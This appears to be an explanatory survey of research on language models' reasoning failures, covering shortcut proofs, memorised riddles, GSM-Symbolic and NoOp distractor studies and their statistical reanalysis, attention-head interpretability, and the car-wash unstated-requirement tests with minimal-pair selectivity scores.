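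Instructions can reduce the habit. Ren and colleagues told GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro how their solutions would be judged, and allowed them to say they could not solve a problem rigorously. The share of solutions with a shortcut fell from 22.3% to 12.6%. The share that were both correct and sound stayed at about 35%, while the models declined to answer 13% of the problems. So this instruction mostly removed guesses without leading the models to many new proofs. A stricter version lowered the share of solutions with a shortcut to 6.9%, but it also eliminated some sound solutions.

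### Familiar questions with a changed rule

A solver can also carry over a whole answer from another problem. In the "progressive" set problem, the models suggested {1, 2, 4, 8, 16}. That would be right for a more familiar question, which forbids three equally spaced numbers, because no three powers of two are equally spaced. But this problem lets the progression contain other numbers in between. The even members therefore break the rule, and so do 1, 4 and 16, which lie in the progression 1, 4, 7, 10, 13, 16.

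Any five numbers fail because at least three are odd or at least three are even, but a set of four can work. Any three members of {1, 2, 3, 4} include two neighbours, and a progression that contains two neighbouring numbers must have difference 1. A model that had tried to build a set one number at a time under the stated definition would have got stuck at the fifth, which strongly hints at the proof.

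The other problem adds a fourth square to the right-hand end of the top row in tic-tac-toe. Three in a row still wins. The solver must find a winning strategy for the first player or explain why the game is a draw. Ordinary tic-tac-toe is a draw, and Mixtral, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and o1-preview gave the same answer for this version.

With the extra square, the first player can force a win by starting at (1,3), the third square of the top row.

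| Reply to (1,3) | First player's next moves | Squares that now win |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere outside the top row | (1,2) | (1,1) and (1,4) |
| (1,2) | (2,2), then (3,3) | (1,1) and (2,3) |
| (1,4) | (2,2), then (1,2) | (1,1) and (3,2) |
| (1,1) | (2,2), (2,1), then (1,2) | (1,4) and (3,2) |

In each case the first player ends with two winning squares, and the opponent can block only one. The move to (2,2) threatens to complete a diagonal at (3,1), so the opponent has to play there. If the opponent's earlier reply was (1,1), this block gives them two squares in the first column. The first player then blocks the column at (2,1), which also threatens to complete the second row at (2,3), so the opponent has to block again.

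o1, o3-mini, Gemini and deepseek-r1 correctly said that the first player wins, but none of them gave a complete strategy that works. Gemini came closest. It started in the centre, from which the first player can also win, and planned to continue at (1,3) even if the opponent was already there.

Boye and Moëll's own solution is incomplete too. They start at (1,3) and say the opponent must block at (1,2), but (1,1) and (1,4) also stop the immediate threat. The strategy they describe covers only one of the four rows in the table. Their conclusion is right, but their explanation would not have earned the mark by the standard they applied to the models.

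They suspect that the many texts describing tic-tac-toe as a draw influenced the models that got the answer wrong. Song and colleagues list this as a general weakness of language models, which often stick to a learned pattern when the context has changed. The tic-tac-toe problem alone can't confirm that memory caused the error, since a weak model might also call an unfamiliar game a draw because it failed to find the win.

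### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *The Riddle Riddle*, because they compare each familiar problem with an altered version. They took 30 well-known riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The explanation is that Friday is the horse's name. In the altered version the cowboy rides out on Monday, and the explanation is that Monday is three days after Friday.

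Nine models answered each version ten times. People did the same task, with six riddles each.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Every model did worse on the altered riddles than on the originals, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance dropped the least. When the models got an altered riddle wrong, they had almost always answered as if the original trick were still there.

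Fascendini and colleagues then tested how well the models remembered the original riddles by giving them the first 40% of each and asking them to continue it word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. If the altered riddles were simply harder or badly worded, remembering the originals should not have made the models worse at solving them. This makes it plausible that memory also affected the tic-tac-toe answers.

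The test gave the models little chance to detect the change, because none of them used its reasoning mode and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. The riddle results cover only the answers that models of early 2026 gave without first working through the problem. The same models might do considerably better with their reasoning switched on, since three of the four reasoning models in Boye and Moëll's study correctly identified that the larger tic-tac-toe board was not a draw.

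However, writing out the steps does not always help. *ReverseMath* (2026) reverses known mathematics problems so that they ask for a different quantity, and reports that models sometimes give the answer to the original. In one example, the correct answer to the new problem was −1. The model correctly calculated 100 − 101 = −1, reasonably objected that a number of feet cannot be negative, and then wrote that 100 − |−1| = 20. That last calculation should give 99, and 20 is the answer to the original problem.

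Models returned the original answer more often on older collections such as MATH-500 than on newer ones such as the 2025 AIME. They may have memorised the older answers in training, but the collections also differ in difficulty and style.

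## School problems with changed or irrelevant numbers

GSM8K is one of the older collections that models may have partly memorised. It dates from 2021 and contains more than 8,000 school word problems, including 1,319 for testing. All the problems can be solved with only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18 a day.

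One way to check whether a high score comes from memory is to change the numbers in a problem, which should make little difference to a solver who has learned the method. Another is to add an irrelevant fact and see whether the solver ignores it.

### Redrawn problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the test problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. Rules in each template keep the problem sensible, for example by ensuring that a quantity divides evenly. The researchers filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new tests of 100 problems each, and ran 25 models on them.

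They also made problems longer by adding clauses. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, and the solver has to find the cost of a 60-minute call, which is 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. An extra clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24. A second takes 25% off any bill over $10, which leaves $18.

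The last version is called NoOp, for "no operation", because it adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. For seven of the models, the table gives the percentage of problems each one solved. The ending "it" in a model's name means it was trained to follow instructions.

| Model | 100 originals | Redrawn | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
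| Gemma-2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers lowered most of these models' scores by a few points and GPT-4o's hardly at all. In a separate comparison, changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. Adding two clauses lowered the weaker models' scores sharply, but this is weak evidence about how they reason, because any solver that sometimes makes mistakes has more chances to make one in a longer problem. That explanation is less convincing for the errors caused by the irrelevant clause, which adds no necessary steps.

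### Five smaller kiwis

In the best-known NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The task is to find how many kiwis he has. The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

o1-preview made a similar mistake with a shopping bill. Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75, 10 notebooks at $11 and a ream of paper at $19, and the question mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. He pays today's prices, which come to 162 + 110 + 19 = $291. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90.

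Phi-3-mini's score fell the most, from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test to 18.0% on the NoOp problems. Even with eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, all without the irrelevant clause, the models that normally did well scored about the same as before.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models try to reproduce solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. They wrote that the models' behaviour "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching". Training problems seldom contain unnecessary facts, so a model that has learned to turn each statement into an operation will do the same with the statement about the small kiwis.

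Some of the clauses are less clearly irrelevant than the one about the kiwis. In one problem, a buyer gets 10 loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is 90 − 30 = $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and got $39. People normally attach an "if" to a question because it matters, and some human solvers would probably make the same subtraction. The study has no human scores to show how many.

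### How much of the drop is chance

The claim that models do worse on redrawn problems depends on their scores on the 100 originals, and those scores are partly luck. Gemma-2-9B-it averaged 79.1% on the 50 redrawn tests, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. The original problems are in effect one more test of the same kind, so the model could easily score three points above that average by chance, without having memorised anything.

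The original study's significance test did not account for this. It treated the score on the original problems as exact and checked only whether the average of the 50 new scores differed from it. The uncertainty in that average is about 3.0/√50 ≈ 0.4 points, so even a one-point gap would look significant.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also pointed out that 21 of the 25 models scored better on the original problems than on a typical redrawn test. But all the models took the same 100 original problems, so the 21 results are not independent confirmations. If those problems happened to be slightly easy, most models would score better on them.

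The 5,000 redrawn problems have a similar weakness. A model that misunderstands how the phone charges work will probably fail most of the 50 versions of that problem. Those failures share one cause, so counting them as 50 separate pieces of evidence makes the result look far more certain than it is. If a drop comes from only a few templates, it might not appear with a different choice of 100 problems.

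Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and used a method that allows for these differences between problems. They fitted this equation to each model's answers:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·v + u

Here p is the probability of a right answer, and v is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a redrawn one. Each template has its own u, which reflects how easy that template is for the model. If b is negative, the redrawn versions are harder than the originals after allowing for the template.

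To measure how much b depends on the choice of problems, they drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and refitted the equation. They did this 2,000 times for each model. They counted a drop as significant if b was negative in more than about 97.5% of the fits.

Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop. But 20 such tests should produce about one false positive by chance, and after a correction for this, only phi-2's drop was still significant. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, fell from 60.0% on the original problems to 39.7% on the redrawn ones.

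The other models may also have been affected. In the rerun, 19 of the 20 models did worse on the redrawn problems, and the average loss across all 20 was 5.3 points. With only 100 original problems, a significance test will miss many real drops of that size. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's loss of 7.1 points was not significant, while a loss of 6.9 points was significant for Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics. The re-evaluation therefore provides only weak evidence against most individual models, but it does not show that they cope equally well with new numbers.

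The rerun also casts doubt on the largest drop in the original results, where Gemma-7B fell from 50.0% to 25.6%. When Długosz and colleagues tested the same model, its score fell only from 48.0% to 47.7%. The original table lists the same average and spread on the redrawn problems for Gemma-7B and Gemma-7B-it. In the rerun, Gemma-7B-it scored 22.8%, so someone probably copied its original result into the Gemma-7B row.

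Mirzadeh and colleagues have replied to an earlier critique by Ivanova and colleagues that made some of the same points. They concede that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a solver who truly understands a problem should get every version of it right, so any variation between versions is already a sign of weakness. This reasonably describes a perfect reasoner, but a solver can fall short of that standard through occasional slips, as people do, without relying on memorised patterns.

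### Larger numbers in the new versions

Długosz and colleagues also found that the redrawn problems contain larger whole numbers than the originals. The share of numbers at or below a given size is up to 12 percentage points lower in the redrawn problems. Models make more slips with larger numbers, so some of the lost accuracy may not come from choosing the wrong method.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this and thought the increase too small to matter. They checked the calculations Gemma-2-9B-it wrote out and found that 98.9% were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the redrawn problems. But small differences add up over a solution. If a problem takes four calculations, these rates imply at least one slip in 4.3% of GSM8K solutions and 6.6% of redrawn ones. That 2.3-point gap is a large part of the 3.4 points the model lost in the rerun.

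When Długosz and colleagues added the size of the numbers to their equation, the drop stopped being significant for four of the eight models. Larger numbers explain more of the drop for some models than for others. After the adjustment, Phi-3.5-mini's odds of solving a redrawn problem were 0.59 times its odds of solving an original, up from 0.33. For Gemma-2B, the ratio only rose from 0.42 to 0.49, so larger numbers account for little of its drop, even though the drop is no longer significant.

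They also tried four other prompts that changed the wording or layout of the worked examples. Five of the eight models showed no significant drop with any of these prompts. For phi-2, the drop persisted when the model worked in ordinary language but disappeared when it wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic. This suggests that phi-2 mostly chose the right operations and then miscalculated.

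Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral provide the best remaining evidence of pattern matching. Larger numbers do not explain their drops in accuracy, which appeared only with the original prompt format. Długosz and colleagues see no explanation other than patterns learned in training, though they cannot rule out that the models are simply sensitive to formatting.

Their analysis does not cover NoOp, where the drops are far too large to be chance. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% on the redrawn problems to 63.1% with an irrelevant clause, and the standard deviation between NoOp tests was only 4.5 points. The cause of the drop is still an open question.

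### Irrelevant clauses and harmless filler

An irrelevant clause makes a problem longer, usually adds a number, and often seems to call for a calculation. Qu and Gomes (2026) separated these effects in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. The original NoOp problems were never public, so they made new ones. Claude Opus 4.7 suggested three clauses for each template, and a person picked one that was plausible but did not change the answer.

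They then wrote two kinds of filler of about the same length. One contains the same numbers as the NoOp clause but gives no reason to calculate with them. In the kiwi problem, it might mention that Oliver lives at number five. The other kind has no numbers at all. Two of the models they tested scored as follows when they wrote out their working:

| Version | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B-it |
|---|---|---|
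| Redrawn problem | 95.0% | 85.9% |
| With filler, no numbers | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| With one extra necessary clause | 91.2% | 76.1% |
| With filler, same numbers as NoOp | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| With NoOp clause | 78.0% | 55.6% |

Extra length had almost no effect on scores. Llama lost about five points when the added text contained an unused number, and another 12 when it also seemed to require a calculation. A third model, Qwen-2.5-14B, lost 0.5 points with the number-free filler, 2.1 with the filler that had numbers, and 15.6 with the NoOp clause. The main problem is therefore that the models treat the clause as part of the calculation.

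Gemma-2-9B-it lost 30 points in Qu and Gomes's test, but 57 in the original study by Mirzadeh and colleagues. The new clauses may be milder, and the prompts also differed. Qu and Gomes gave no examples, while Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight worked examples before each problem. Every number in those examples is needed for the answer, so a model could reasonably infer that it should use every number in the problem too. The size of a NoOp drop therefore depends a good deal on how researchers set up the test.

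### Where the plan goes wrong

Qu and Gomes also looked inside the models. Llama-3.3-70B processes text in 80 layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers that the model keeps for every token. They propose that these lists pass through four stages as the model solves a problem. For the one about Janet's ducks, the stages would be:

| Stage | Result | Complete by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Schema abstraction | The story without Janet or the ducks: a quantity, two deductions and a price | 22 |
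| Operation planning | (x − y − z) × u | 36 |
| Operand binding | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 | 40 |
| Computation | 18 | 80 |

Part of the evidence comes from simple classifiers trained to read information from the model's internal activations at the position just before the answer. At layer 22, their accuracy at detecting names and objects from the story fell from 78% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The numbers from the problem became readable at layer 40, and the final answer became readable between layers 40 and 80. The planning stage has no such classifier, because one problem can have many equivalent formulas and nobody knows which one the model is using.

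To locate that stage, the researchers took 346 pairs of problems in which Llama had solved the version with filler but failed the matching NoOp version. While the model worked on the NoOp problem, they replaced its internal representation of the question with the one from the filler version. Up to layer 22, this fully undid the irrelevant clause's effect on the probability of the right answer. By layer 36, it undid only a tenth of the effect. They conclude that the damage happens between these layers, while the model is planning its operations.

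In those layers, the researchers identified 297 attention heads that respond to the irrelevant clause. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token to another. Some of the 297 make the model more likely to use the clause, and others make it less likely. When the researchers switched off all 297, Llama solved only 2% of the problems it had previously got right, compared with 98% when they switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads in other layers.

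The mistakes were also of the expected kind. In one problem, a fog bank takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a city 42 miles across, so covering the whole city takes 398 ÷ 3 × 42 = 5,572 minutes. With the 297 heads off, Llama worked out the time per mile but never multiplied by 42, and answered 398. With the random heads off, it used the right method but got 5,570. Two annotators read 60 failures of each type without knowing which heads were off. They blamed wrong or missing operations for 91% of the failures with the 297 heads off and 10% of those with the random heads off.

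Doubling the output of the heads that push against the clause repaired 51% of the failed NoOp problems. But doubling random heads repaired 19%, and doubling the heads that push towards the clause repaired 33%, which is odd if those heads mislead the model. The random heads also came only from other layers. The results are therefore better evidence that these layers matter than that these particular heads do.

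If this account is right, the models form a plan that doesn't depend on the names in the story, so they do more than match the surface of the text. But the plan can include an operation merely because the wording of a clause suggests it, much as in direct translation.

### Several distractors at once

A distractor is a true but irrelevant statement added to a problem, often with a number in it. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, added three kinds of distractor to two collections of Bangla school problems, MGSM and MSVAMP. If a problem says that Rina has 18 mangoes and gives away 10, a distractor might state how many mangoes her brother has, how much each mango weighs, or how many she planned to buy but didn't. Statements about someone else's quantities caused the most errors.

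| Model | MGSM | MGSM with distractors | MSVAMP | MSVAMP with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.4% | 13.7% | 53.7% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.8% | 54.3% | 72.3% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.8% | 62.9% | 78.2% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.0% | 70.5% | 81.1% | 66.9% |

Although the two Qwen3 models are reasoning models, they lost between 14 and 20 points. Qwen3-8B lost 17.5 on MGSM and 14.2 on MSVAMP. The test was harsher than NoOp because each altered problem had 2.7 distractors on average. Some of the loss may come from a limit of 7,168 tokens per reply. Qwen3-8B wrote about 2,000 tokens for a typical MGSM problem and almost 3,700 when the problem had distractors, so the limit may have cut off some of its longest solutions.

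Larger models had trouble in Bangla too. GPT-4.1 solved 64.9% of the MGSM problems with distractors and 63.2% of the MSVAMP ones, but Al Nazi and colleagues don't report its scores on the unaltered Bangla problems. Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) report in *BanglaMATH* that distractors easily misled Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Both models did better on the unaltered problems when the researchers translated them into English, so results in Bangla may overstate how easily distractors mislead them in English.

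Al Nazi and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B to list every quantity in a problem, mark the irrelevant ones, and connect the rest into a calculation for a computer to carry out. Distractors still lowered its score by 14.4 points on MGSM and 12.0 on MSVAMP, somewhat less than for Qwen3-8B, and it wrote about a ninth as much text. In a separate comparison on MSVAMP problems with distractors, the version trained to mark irrelevant quantities solved 65.4%, while a version trained without that step solved 60.4%. The two were almost level on problems without distractors. Making the model decide explicitly which quantities are relevant therefore helps, but it doesn't come close to removing the problem.

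### Frontier models

The effect of new numbers is now small. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models or settings on GSM8K, GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Plus, which alters GSM8K problems by rewording them, changing numbers or operations, and adding distractors. The table shows how many percentage points the models' scores dropped from their GSM8K scores. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 used a medium amount of reasoning.

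| Model | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| o3 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Average of all 14 | 2.4 | 5.4 |

All 14 models did worse on both altered collections, so the changes still have some effect. But the drop is hard to attribute to weak reasoning, because GPT-5.1 lost only 2.2 points on GSM-Symbolic with minimal reasoning, less than half of what it lost when it reasoned more.

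These figures also don't show how much irrelevant clauses still affect models, because GSM-Plus includes other kinds of changes too. A model could solve every reworded problem and still do badly on those with irrelevant clauses. The newest model compared, GPT-5.1, dates from late 2025, so the results don't show whether the leading models of late 2026 would still subtract Oliver's small kiwis.

Singh and colleagues then rewrote the stories while keeping the numbers and answers, for example by turning a spreading plague into a spreading rumour. GPT-5's score fell by 2.6 points on the rewritten GSM8K problems and 9.1 on the rewritten GSM-Plus problems. These drops overstate the effect of changing the story, because the researchers discarded many of the rewritten problems that three other models had all solved.

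At this level of accuracy, flaws in the problems start to matter. In one GSM8K problem, Watson works ten hours a day, five days a week, for $10 an hour, plus a weekly bonus of $300. The solver has to find Watson's earnings for April. The expected answer is 4 × (500 + 300) = $3,200, which treats April as exactly four weeks. April has 30 days, so a model that reads the question more carefully and counts the two extra days may be marked wrong.

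## Whether to walk or drive to the car wash

The kiwi problem includes every fact needed to solve it, plus an irrelevant one. Other questions leave out a necessary fact because everyone knows it. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral that they wanted to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four chatbots recommended walking. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

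The question needs no arithmetic, but it misleads in the same way as the one about Steve's planks. It gives a distance, which would normally decide whether to walk or drive, but the unstated requirement that the car be at the car wash makes the distance irrelevant. The model o1-preview missed the same kind of requirement when its answer had a runner cross a swimming pool on foot.

That month, Wunderlich tested 53 models on the question for Opper, a company that sells access to them, and reported the results in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single attempt, 42 chose walking. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five chose driving every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 33 never did.

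Some of the right answers came with reasons unrelated to where the car was. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories, producing food takes energy, and driving 50 metres therefore pollutes less. All ten later runs repeated this argument but concluded that the user should walk.

The survey company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same two options, and 71.5% chose driving. Only seven of the 53 models did better than that over ten runs. The human figure is rough, because people tapping one of two buttons with nothing at stake sometimes answer carelessly.

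### Driving to the car wash and driving for coffee

To measure how much weight models give to distance, Li, Zhang and colleagues asked seven open models the car wash question at 14 distances from 10 m to 100 km (*The Model Says Walk*, 2026, heavily revised that September). As a control, they asked the same models whether to walk or drive to a coffee shop.

Whether to walk or drive to get coffee should depend on the distance. Washing the car requires taking it to the car wash, so a model that applied this requirement properly would favour driving at any distance.

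The models wrote no working in this test. Li and colleagues added "Final:" after the question and measured the probability of each answer as the next word. Their score is

s = log(probability of "walk" / probability of "drive"),

which is positive when the model favours walking. The table shows the shortest distance tested at which each model favoured driving.

| Model | Car wash | Coffee shop |
|---|---|---|
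| Qwen3-4B | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 km | Never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 m | 500 m |

So the models did take some account of the car. At 10 m, Qwen3.5-27B scored 6.1 for coffee, which makes "walk" about 450 times as probable as "drive". For the car wash it scored 2.4, which still favours walking but makes "walk" only 11 times as probable, a 40-fold drop in the odds.

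In every model, the car wash score fell with distance much as the coffee score did, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. Li and colleagues conclude that the requirement shifts the preference towards driving but does not override the effect of distance. The shift is only roughly constant. For Qwen3-8B, it was 8.8 at 10 m but averaged 4.9 over all distances.

GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving at every distance, but its curve had the same shape as the others. Its preference for walking was weak even for coffee, at only 0.9 for a distance of 10 m, so a modest shift was enough to reverse it. On a similar question about a tyre shop 80 m away, it favoured driving in only four of six phrasings. In Wunderlich's test, which required a reason, it chose driving once in ten attempts.

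An unstated requirement can outweigh distance if it shifts the model's choice enough. When the task was to get a large purchase home, four of six models chose the sensible option at every distance from 50 m to 50 km.

The first version of the paper made the stronger claim that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal. Li and colleagues had measured this by comparing the effect of replacing "get my car washed" with "buy a coffee" to the effect of replacing 100 m with 100 km. The second change is more drastic, because hardly anyone would walk 100 km for any purpose. With vaguer replacements, such as "not far from my home" for the distance, the ratio for the same six models ranged from 1.2 to 18.7. In the revision, they therefore treat the ratios as a qualitative ranking only.

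### Five kinds of unstated requirement

Li and colleagues also wrote a 500-prompt test to see whether the problem goes beyond car washes. It includes 142 questions in which a tempting option conflicts with an unstated requirement. Most of the other prompts are variants of these. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times, and another language model graded the replies. The table shows the average share of correct answers to the 142 questions.

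| What the solver has to notice | Example | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| An object must be present | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| A step or time window matters | The shop has already closed | 81.7% |
| The place must offer the service | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| The means must be able to do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition must hold | Nobody can drive on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

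Questions about presence were the hardest by a wide margin, though models differed greatly. Llama 4 Scout got 29.4% of them right and Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.1%. One plausible reason is that a flat tyre or a sofa is easy to recognise as an obstacle, while the problem with walking to a car wash only becomes clear when the solver pictures someone arriving there without a car.

Nineteen of the questions had three versions, in which the cue towards the wrong answer was strong, medium or weak. Accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3% as the cue weakened, which suggests that cues such as a short distance do lead models to the wrong answer. But some of this rise is poor evidence that models noticed the requirement. In the weak version of the car wash question, the car wash is two miles away, and many people would drive that far even to buy a coffee.

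### Minimal pairs and selectivity

A model could answer all these questions correctly by always choosing the option that the requirement would call for, such as driving. To detect this, researchers need questions where the requirement is absent. A minimal pair is two versions of a question that differ in one small fact that changes the correct answer.

The 500-prompt test contains pairs of this kind, but the two versions of a pair often differ in more than the requirement, and their lengths differ by about ten words on average. In the car wash pair, the second version asks about picking up a gift card from the counter for a friend's birthday, so the person can walk.

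Li and colleagues therefore built a second collection, CORE-100, with 100 more closely matched pairs, whose two versions differ in length by at most two words. For instance, one version might mention a couch, which needs a vehicle to move, and the other a lamp, which a person can carry. They kept a pair only if at least four of five human raters preferred the cautious option in one version and the other option in its partner. In July 2026, ten models answered each version seven times by choosing one of two options.

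Selectivity is the rate at which a model chooses the cautious option when the requirement holds, minus the rate when it doesn't. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it every time when the requirement held and 18% of the time when it didn't, so its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. The human raters' selectivity was 0.87. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical model. Some differences look off by 0.01 because of rounding.

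| | Cautious when required | Cautious when not required | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Always cautious | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

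A test of only trick questions would use just the first column, where a model that always chooses caution ties with Claude Opus 4.6 for first place. With the second column, Claude Opus 4.6 also drops from first to fourth among the real models, and GPT-5.4 falls behind Qwen3-32B.

The human score is probably too high, because the same ratings were used both to choose which pairs to keep and to calculate the score. Selectivity also counts both mistakes equally, though one is often worse than the other. Someone who needlessly drives to collect a gift card still gets it, but someone who walks to the car wash to have their car washed has to go home and fetch the car.

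When the requirement held, the models again did worst on the 16 pairs about presence, choosing correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% to nearly 100% on the other kinds. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on these 16 pairs, but GPT-5.4 was right only 47% of the time. One question asks whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car. On average, the models chose driving in 46% of attempts.

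The models can mostly use the missing fact once someone supplies it. Adding a clause that stated the fact raised Llama 4 Scout's success rate across all kinds of question from 80% to 97%, while adding a clause of similar length without it made no difference.

### Prompts that make the model state the goal

Writing down the goal before answering might help a model that has the relevant knowledge but fails to apply it. Jo (2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, with the car wash 100 m away and 20 attempts for each prompt.

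| Added to the question | Chose driving |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| The role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| The role and facts about the user and car | 6 of 20 |
| The role and a four-step structure | 17 of 20 |
| The role, the structure and the facts | 19 of 20 |

The four steps are Situation, Task, Action and Result, a structure people use to prepare for job interviews. Under "Task", the model had to write what the user needed to accomplish. This line was mainly about the car in all 17 successful attempts, for example "Get your car to the car wash", and about the person in the three failures. The model then builds on this line, as it does with any working it writes out.

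The facts in the third row were that the user, Sarah, was at home and that her Honda Civic was in the driveway. These facts are enough to answer correctly, but the model did so in only 30% of attempts, compared with 85% with the four steps. Each rate is imprecise because it comes from only 20 attempts, but the 95% intervals (15–52% and 64–95%) do not overlap.

Longer responses alone probably don't explain the gain. With only the role, the model took about 7.6 seconds to respond and always failed, while it took 7.9 seconds with the four steps. It is less certain that the wording of the task line caused the right answers, because a model that was already likely to recommend driving might also be more likely to write about the car. Jo did not compare the structure with a simple request to think step by step.

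In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tried the same short prompt on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose driving in all 100 attempts. Jo then placed the four steps inside the system prompt of an interview-coaching app. A system prompt contains the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's question, and this one was more than 60 lines long. The model now chose driving in 0 of 20 attempts with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

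Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate trial with the app, one response began "Short answer: Walk", but went through the four steps, noted that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving.

That response seems to have been unusual. In the condition where the model never chose driving, none of the 20 responses mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so the model wasn't just noticing this too late. The system prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and to use 30 to 60 words for most answers, and either instruction could have kept it from working through the steps properly. Jo never gave Sonnet 4.6 the question by itself, so it is unclear how much of its perfect score came from the four steps.

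### Testing the prompts on both versions

Jo used only a question where driving is the right answer, so a prompt that made the model recommend driving for every errand would also have scored 100%.

Li and colleagues tested three similar prompts on GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1, using both halves of their minimal pairs. One prompt asked the model to think step by step, another to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and the third to break the goal into the steps or resources it requires. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model improved selectivity by more than chance could easily explain: asking DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal raised its score by 0.04.

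For GPT-5.4, listing the conditions raised the rate of needless caution by 4.9 percentage points and the rate of correct caution by only 0.4. The model had about eight points to gain overall, because it was failing more than half of its attempts on the presence questions, although Li and colleagues attribute the small gain to its already being close to the maximum. No prompt gained more than 0.4 points, so the prompts did almost nothing for the questions where they should have helped most.

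Another prompt asked the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. This hardly changed how often DeepSeek R1 was cautious when caution was needed, but it raised the rate of needless caution by 31 points. Selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

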